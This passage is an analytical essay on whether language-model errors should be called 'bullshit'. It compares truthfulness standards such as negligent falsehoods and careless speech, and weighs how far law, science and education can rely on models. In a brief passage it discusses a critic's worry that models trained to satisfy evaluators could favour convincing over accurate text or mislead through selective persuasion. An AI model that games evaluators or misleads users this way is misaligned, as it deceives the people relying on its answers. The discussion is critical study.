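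A company could not escape product liability by agreeing that its chatbot bullshits by design. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* objects that "hallucination" makes an inaccurate answer look like a defect when the system is acting as designed. But in product liability law, something that works as designed can still be defective, because the design itself may be unsafe.

### A label that fits every output

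People who write standards need to decide which outputs are acceptable. Gunkel and Coghlan think an output-based account of bullshit would be more useful than the process-based account that Hicks and his co-authors take from Frankfurt. It would avoid the comparison with a human mind and would also cover models that developers have trained to be correct. These models appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading, but they still sometimes produce false, illogical or shallow text.

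Gunkel and Coghlan also want an account of bullshit to class some outputs as bullshit and not others. Wyatt illustrates this with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on a philosophical topic, none of which exists. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds serious flaws that the author had missed. Most people would call only the list bullshit, but Hicks and his co-authors have to call the review bullshit too.

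Under Wyatt's own definition, which simplifies one by the philosopher Florian Cova, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it does not further any of the inquiry's aims. In one of Cova's examples, a waiter describes sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The description has some connection to the facts, but doesn't help the customer decide what to order. Faults such as vagueness, inaccuracy or fabrication make it more likely that an assertion is bullshit. One drawback of the definition is that an honest mistake can count as bullshit, because an expert who researches a question carefully and gets it wrong may not further the inquiry either.

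Regulators need a label that separates some outputs from others. Bullshit in Hicks and colleagues' sense covers every answer from every language model, so a rule based on it would have to ban or allow them all. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) similarly asks for concepts that target specific types of bad output or use instead of blanket moral judgements.

A label for a process can still be useful. The word "unpasteurised" on a bottle of milk doesn't show whether that bottle is contaminated, but a shop that reads it knows that nobody has heated the milk to kill bacteria. Likewise, a company that accepts the bullshit thesis knows that generating the text involved no check on its truth, so it has to add one. In Fast Company's *Why experts are using the word bullshit to describe AI's flaws*, Hicks similarly argues that the label helps consumers and regulators understand why models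 often get things wrong. Fisher (2024) says more explicitly in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that models with appropriate guardrails need not bullshit. But the label can't show whether those guardrails are good enough, so somebody still has to examine the outputs.

### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have recognised this. An evaluator would first decide whether a statement was too likely to be false, given its context and how confident it sounded. Even a statement that is probably true can fail if it sounds certain. The evaluator would then consider what information the system had, what current AI can understand about the topic, and how strict the standards are in that field.

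The standard would allow unusual views. A system could even suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues expect the required level of truthfulness to rise as the technology improves, and think penalties should increase sharply with the severity of the falsehood.

Evans and colleagues think AI needs its own rules, partly because legal penalties for lying often depend on an intention to deceive and so may not cover falsehoods from a machine that has no intentions. They would hold developers responsible for building systems that are not reliably truthful, and "principals", the people or companies directing a system, responsible for causing it to state falsehoods. If there was good reason for the system to rely on a source that turned out to be wrong, the falsehood was probably not negligent, and nobody should face a penalty.

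Two kinds of institution would apply the standard. Certifiers would test systems before release to measure how often they state negligent falsehoods and how bad the worst ones are. Adjudicators would investigate complaints about released systems. Governments or the industry could set up either.

Walters might have done better under this standard than under Georgia law. ChatGPT had already replied that it could not read the document it then summarised, so the available information was arguably enough to identify the summary as unreliable. An adjudicator would have to weigh this against the warnings, but could find the statement negligent even if OpenAI had been as careful as any other company.

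### A wrong dose

Suppose a pharmacy has a chatbot on its website with access to the leaflets for its medicines. A parent asks how much of a syrup to give a child. The correct dose is 5 ml, but the chatbot confidently answers 15 ml. The accounts classify this answer and two variations on it as follows.

| Chatbot's answer | Hicks and colleagues | Wyatt | Evans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ml, without consulting the leaflet | bullshit | not bullshit | acceptable |
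| 15 ml, although the leaflet says 5 ml | bullshit | bullshit | negligent falsehood |
| 15 ml, from a leaflet with a misprint | bullshit | bullshit | probably not negligent |

The process label is useful to the pharmacy before release because it implies that the pharmacy should not rely on the model alone for doses, and could have a second program check each one against the leaflet. After release, the label doesn't help decide which answers deserve a penalty. Wyatt's account separates right doses from wrong ones, but only Evans and colleagues' standard identifies the wrong doses that the system should have been able to recognize as wrong.

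A certifier also has to decide how many errors are too many. Suppose the chatbot gets 10 out of 2,000 test questions about doses wrong, or 0.5%. Wyatt defines bullshitting as using a process that produces bullshit more often than not, so this chatbot is not bullshitting. He would still call it a bullshitter in this setting because it is disposed to produce some. If parents ask it 20,000 such questions a month, it will give about 100 wrong doses. The acceptable rate depends on how much harm a wrong dose does, and neither definition of bullshit provides a limit. Evans and colleagues' phrase "unacceptably likely" allows for a limit, but someone still has to set it.

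The developer is more likely to be at fault if the model had the leaflet but didn't use it, and the pharmacy is if it had told the model to answer without looking anything up. A parent who sued the pharmacy could argue, like Moffatt, that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. The pharmacy could point to its warnings, as OpenAI did, but this parent, unlike Riehl, believed the answer and acted on it.

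### Truth or credibility?

Claims about doses are easy to evaluate because certifiers can check them against a reliable leaflet. On harder questions, certifiers can judge only whether a statement seems true on the evidence they have. One critic of Evans and colleagues' proposal therefore argues that it would measure credibility rather than truth. Developers would train their models to satisfy the evaluators, which would reward convincing text over accurate text wherever the evaluators were mistaken or easy to fool. A poorly designed standard could therefore make models better at bullshitting, since being convincing is the aim that Hicks and his colleagues attribute to ChatGPT.

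The critic also worries that a model pressured to avoid detectable falsehoods might mislead people in other ways, such as through stories or emotional appeals, and that its certificate might make them less cautious. For example, the pharmacy's chatbot might give every dose correctly but sell an expensive brand by mentioning only its advantages.

Evans and colleagues admit that evaluators can identify only suspected falsehoods, and want them to explain their decisions and keep many of them open to revision. They also suggest that users question a system about its own answers, such as whether an independent auditor would find them misleading. This helps only if evaluators can also catch false replies to those questions. It seems sensible to begin with facts that are easy to check, such as drug doses, and to make no wider promise about the system.

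### Careless speech

Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell considered a broader duty in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They use "careless speech" to mean plausible, confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Like Wyatt's account, this definition is based on defects in the answers. The duty would fall on the companies that provide the models, so it would apply whether or not a program can care about anything.

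Wachter and her colleagues mainly worry that many subtle errors will accumulate and degrade science, education and shared public knowledge. They found that EU law imposed only limited duties of truth, in particular sectors, and proposed requiring providers to align their models better with the truth through open, democratic processes.

A general duty on providers would cover harm that Evans and colleagues' adjudicators could easily miss, since they would respond to complaints and concentrate on severe falsehoods. If the pharmacy's chatbot slightly exaggerated the benefits of a cough syrup to a million customers, perhaps none of them would have a claim worth bringing, but the duty could still require the provider to find and correct the pattern. However, somebody would have to decide what counts as an exaggeration when the evidence is disputed, and they could be wrong even if a democratic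 process gave them the authority to decide.

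## How should people rely on language models in science, law and education?

Hicks and his co-authors advise readers to be wary of relying on anything a language model produces. This advice follows from their thesis if they mean that nobody should believe a statement merely because a model made it. But the thesis doesn't imply that people should keep models away from work where accuracy matters, because a process can be indifferent to truth and still give the right answer nearly every time. Whether to use models for such work depends on how often they are wrong and how easily someone can catch the errors, and both differ a great deal between fields.

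### Trusting a speaker and using an instrument

Routledge compares a language model to a compass. The needle only responds to the Earth's magnetic field, but it still helps a walker find north. In the same way, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. How well this works depends on the training data and fine-tuning.

He concludes that it is misleading to call a model indifferent to truth. The analogy doesn't support this, since a compass is completely indifferent to where north is. The analogy does show that an indifferent device can be reliable, which matters more to the user. Hicks and his co-authors could accept that much, because they grant that ChatGPT tracks the truth incidentally.

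In *Bullshit universities*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) accept the bullshit thesis and add that AI cannot testify, because telling somebody something means taking responsibility for it, and a machine cannot do that. But they argue that people can still learn from an AI's output, because a record of reliability can make that output evidence. If a program has only ever reported rain when it was raining, its report is a reason to believe that it is raining, just as wet umbrellas are.

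However, a model's track record has to cover the kind of question being asked. A compass is useful partly because its errors are regular, so a walker can look up the difference between magnetic north and true north and correct for it. A language model's errors are harder to correct for, because a model that correctly answers fifty questions about famous court cases may still invent an obscure case.

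People also tend to trust computers too much, especially when the computers are usually right. Sparrow and Flenady describe this tendency as automation bias. Watching a machine for rare mistakes is often more demanding than doing the task oneself, so people stop watching.

### What happened to the technical fixes

Hicks and his co-authors noted in 2024 that models connected to a search engine were still fairly likely to give fake information unless users gave them very specific instructions. They also had doubts about Wolfram Alpha and step-by-step training.

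Legal research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation look up documents and then write an answer based on them. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Magesh and colleagues reported in 2025 that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The tests date from 2024, and the makers have changed their products since then.

Specialised legal research tools can still fail. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It lists three American rulings from late April 2026 involving lawyers who filed invented cases after using LexisNexis or CoCounsel, two commercial legal research products. These rulings don't show how often such tools fail, because nobody reports the searches that went well.

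Step-by-step reasoning has achieved much more than one might expect from the 2024 paper, most clearly in mathematics, where a computer can check the steps.

### Science: what a checker can and cannot do

The paper's example from science is the 2023 test in which ChatGPT supplied five references that did not exist. A reader could have discovered this in a few minutes by searching for the titles.

A recent proof shows how far people can rely on a model when the check is much stronger. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks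 every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Reading the proof's 17 million lines at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. Mathematicians can rely on it without reading it all because Lean, the software that checks it, rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check works whether or not Claude cared about the truth, and even if Claude guessed some of the lines. People still have to trust Lean and confirm that the statement it checked is the Riemann hypothesis.

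Angjelin Hila, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, sees a drawback in AI proofs certified by the proof checker Lean. *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) describes them as the clearest case of reliably true knowledge that people no longer need to understand in order to use. Someone who wants to know why a theorem holds, or to adapt the method to another problem, needs more than the certificate.

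Most scientific claims have no such checker. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of the world. To find out whether a drug lowers blood pressure, for example, researchers have to give it to patients and measure the result, and those measurements can be wrong.

Scientists can still easily check parts of a model's answer by looking up a reference, reading the paper to see whether it supports the claim, or rerunning a calculation. These checks catch different errors. A search for the titles would have shown that all five of ChatGPT's references were fake, but it would not show that the model had misreported a real paper. Even an accurate report of a paper is no help if the original experiment was flawed.

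### Law: invented cases and the duty to verify

Lawyers can look up any case they cite. "ChatGPT is bullshit" mentions a lawyer who did not do this in the 2023 American case Mata v. Avianca. The brief, which ChatGPT had helped to write, cited seven cases that did not exist. One of them, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, named a real judge as a member of the court that had supposedly decided it.

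Many others have since made the same mistake. By 23 November 2026, Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represent themselves (Nadia Hicks of the Free Law Project, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). In Britain, a barrister's separate count of suspected and confirmed cases reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

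The number of cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The decline may be smaller than it looks, because he adds some cases late. His database held 1,398 cases in early May and had grown by 936 by late November, but he dates only 928 cases to April or later, so at least eight of the added cases were older. The counts for recent quarters will therefore probably rise.

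But lawyers are using AI more. Nadia Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working temporarily at firms, said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is rising while the number of AI errors caught in court falls, the rate of caught errors is falling even faster. This could be because models invent fewer cases, lawyers check more, or judges miss errors that are harder to spot.

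Some errors are harder to spot. In February 2026, a US federal appeals court ordered a lawyer, Heather Hersh, to pay $2,500 for a brief that contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Most of the quotations were attributed to real cases. The brief also said that an earlier court had reversed a penalty when it had upheld it. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026) observed that false quotations from real cases now often replace fake cases, which are easier to recognise. A lawyer who only confirmed that each case existed would have missed most of the errors.

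Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse. Charlotin's later figures don't support that, but Elrod's ruling doesn't depend on it. Under the ruling, a lawyer who uses AI must make sure that the legal claims and sources it produces are trustworthy, and can no longer plead ignorance of the risk. Her court had considered requiring lawyers to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that the existing duty to file accurate documents was enough.

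In April, the Sixth Circuit reached the same conclusion in *United States v. Farris* (2026), another appeals court case. The defendant's lawyer admitted to drafting his briefs with AI. The judges took him off the case and refused to pay him for the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). They wrote that lawyers must verify both the citations and the propositions they put before a court (quoted in Reason, 2026). That requirement covers real cases that don't support the argument as well as invented ones.

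In the English case *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, a barrister had cited a nonexistent housing case, El Gendi, under a reference number that belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates. Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as official law reports. She said this was no different from their responsibility when they rely on a trainee's work. Lawyers must check the work even of a trainee who cares about the truth, so the duty to check AI research doesn't depend on whether language models bullshit.

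The damage can go well beyond a fine. Charlotin's database includes a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist. In a Georgia criminal case, the state's supreme court threw out a trial court's order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Britain's Crown Prosecution Service also relied on a fictitious case in connection with a decision to continue prosecuting a child. The High Court called this "unsatisfactory" but decided that it did not affect the outcome (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). The reference may have come from an AI-generated search summary, according to a Guardian report mentioned in EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026).

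### Education: a correct answer is not enough

A court wants an accurate brief and doesn't mind who drafted it. But a teacher assigns an essay so that the student will learn by writing it, and having ChatGPT write it defeats this purpose even if every sentence is true.

Michael Hicks told Times Higher Education in 2024 that he hoped the word "bullshit" might dissuade students from using the technology. He thought unprepared students were handing their thinking to a machine that acts as if it understands, when the students themselves probably understood more than they realised. He had also seen many more C and D grades among first- and second-year students, and thought AI was probably the reason.

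Routledge considers this strategy counterproductive. He cites a survey in which 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment in 2025, up from 53% in 2024. Researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted AI-written coursework. Markers failed to notice 94% of it, and it earned grades about half a classification above the average student's. This casts doubt on Hicks's explanation of the low grades. He may have noticed mainly the bad AI essays and mistaken the good ones for the work of good students.

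Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the rhetoric of bullshit also hinders efforts to reduce harm. It encourages universities to impose AI bans he thinks they cannot enforce, or to retreat to supervised exams, which he thinks encourage shallow learning. He would rather have teachers bring AI into their courses and train students to question its output. He suggests narrower terms for particular faults, such as "botsplaining" for confident explanations with no basis and "botlicking" for sycophantic answers that threaten critical thinking.

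The usage figures show that a ban would be hard to enforce, but they are not evidence that the word "bullshit" made anything worse, since use might have risen just as fast without it. A teacher can also accept the label without supporting a ban. Cao (2025), in *Don't Be Sorry, Just Declare It*, calls ChatGPT a master bullshit artist and then proposes principles for using it ethically in teaching.

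Sparrow and Flenady want to keep AI out of most teaching, but only part of their case depends on the claim that its output is bullshit. They also argue that students learn facts partly by learning how to do things, that teachers are role models, and that education is social. They would teach students how to use AI in separate study-skills units and spend money on smaller classes. They doubt that teachers would keep checking AI-generated grades and feedback. If the AI were usually right, automation bias would lead teachers to stop reading the essays, and AI would be grading work written by AI.

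A rebuttal, *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism*, argues that people have learned for centuries from tools that are not moral agents. It also argues that Sparrow and Flenady compare AI with an idealised university, when many students have little contact with their teachers. The first point is correct, since a textbook cannot take responsibility for its sentences either, although its author and publisher can. The second is less convincing as a defence of AI, because Sparrow and Flenady also criticise large, impersonal courses and propose to change them.

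Experiments could help decide between these positions, but few good ones exist. A Stanford review from November 2026, described in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026), found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Routledge says that research on teaching clearly favours bringing AI into courses, but with so few causal studies, that consensus cannot rest on much direct evidence that students learn more this way. The review also gives little support to Sparrow and Flenady's broad opposition, because the way students used AI made a difference.

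### Does the word change anyone's trust?

Hicks hopes that students who hear the word "bullshit" will rely less on ChatGPT, while Routledge expects the word to shut down useful discussion. Testing for either effect would require comparing people who have heard the word with similar people who have not, and Routledge's figures on student use do not make that comparison.

Researchers could test whether describing a chatbot's errors as "bullshit" rather than "hallucinations" helps people use it well. They could give two groups the same chatbot, tell one group that it sometimes hallucinates and the other that it bullshits, and count how many false answers each group accepts. They would also have to count how many true answers each group rejects, since a word that made people distrust everything would not help them use the tool well.

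The effect may be small. 4TU. Ethics and Technology's *I know very well, but all the same…* describes the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA. She had watched him write the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The article argues that knowing how a chatbot works does not protect people from becoming attached to it, because the attachment comes from what they want, not what they believe. A lawyer with a deadline may similarly want a false citation to be real, though believing a citation is different from becoming attached to a chatbot.

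### When is it worth checking?

Ethan Landes accepts that models bullshit, and in the University of Kent article he suggests that people use them only for things within their "epistemic reach", meaning things they could find out for themselves. He gives the example of a bored museum visitor who makes up a clever remark about a Monet painting. If a friend looks closely at the painting and sees that the remark is right, the friend has learned something, even though the remark was bullshit. But a friend who simply believed it would have no good reason to keep believing it once the visitor confessed to making it up.

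But Landes's idea of reach is very wide. It includes experimental physics, which most people could check only after many years of training. A practical rule also has to consider what a check costs and what happens if nobody makes one. Suppose an answer has probability p of being wrong, acting on a wrong answer costs L, a check costs c, and the check catches a share d of wrong answers. Without the check, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected cost is c + (1 − d)pL. The check is worth making when

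c < d × p × L.

If even the cheaper of these two options costs more than doing the work without a model, it is better not to use one.

If a lawyer's brief contains 20 citations from a model, each with a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If a false citation would cost $10,000 in fines, lost fees and harm to the client, the expected loss is about $1,800. Reading the cited passages for five minutes each, at $300 an hour, costs $500, which is clearly worth it if it catches nearly every error.

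If a better model reduces the chance of error to 0.1% per citation, the expected loss falls to about $200, and checking no longer seems worth $500. But the lawyer doesn't bear the whole loss. A false citation also wastes the court's time, can mislead a judge and harms public confidence in the courts. Courts therefore have good reason to require verification even as models improve, instead of letting each lawyer decide whether to check.

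In science, how thoroughly a researcher should check a model's answer depends on how they will use it. Suppose a model tells a biologist that a protein contributes to a disease and cites a paper. Confirming that the paper exists takes a minute, reading it takes an hour, and repeating its experiment might take six months. If the biologist only wants an idea for what to read next, a wrong answer wastes an hour at most, so no further check is needed. Before starting a trial in patients, it would be reasonable to repeat the experiment, even though the answer is no more likely to be wrong, because a mistake could injure people and waste millions of dollars.

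Checking a chatbot's answer can be good practice for a student. Suppose a calculus student asks for a function whose derivative is xeˣ, and the chatbot answers (x − 1)eˣ. The student can confirm this in a minute by differentiating the answer, which gives eˣ + (x − 1)eˣ, or xeˣ. A student who asks why a war began has no such quick test and may know too little to notice a bad answer, so a textbook or a teacher is a better place to start. If the student asks the chatbot to write the whole essay, the formula leaves out the main harm, because the student loses the practice even when p is zero.
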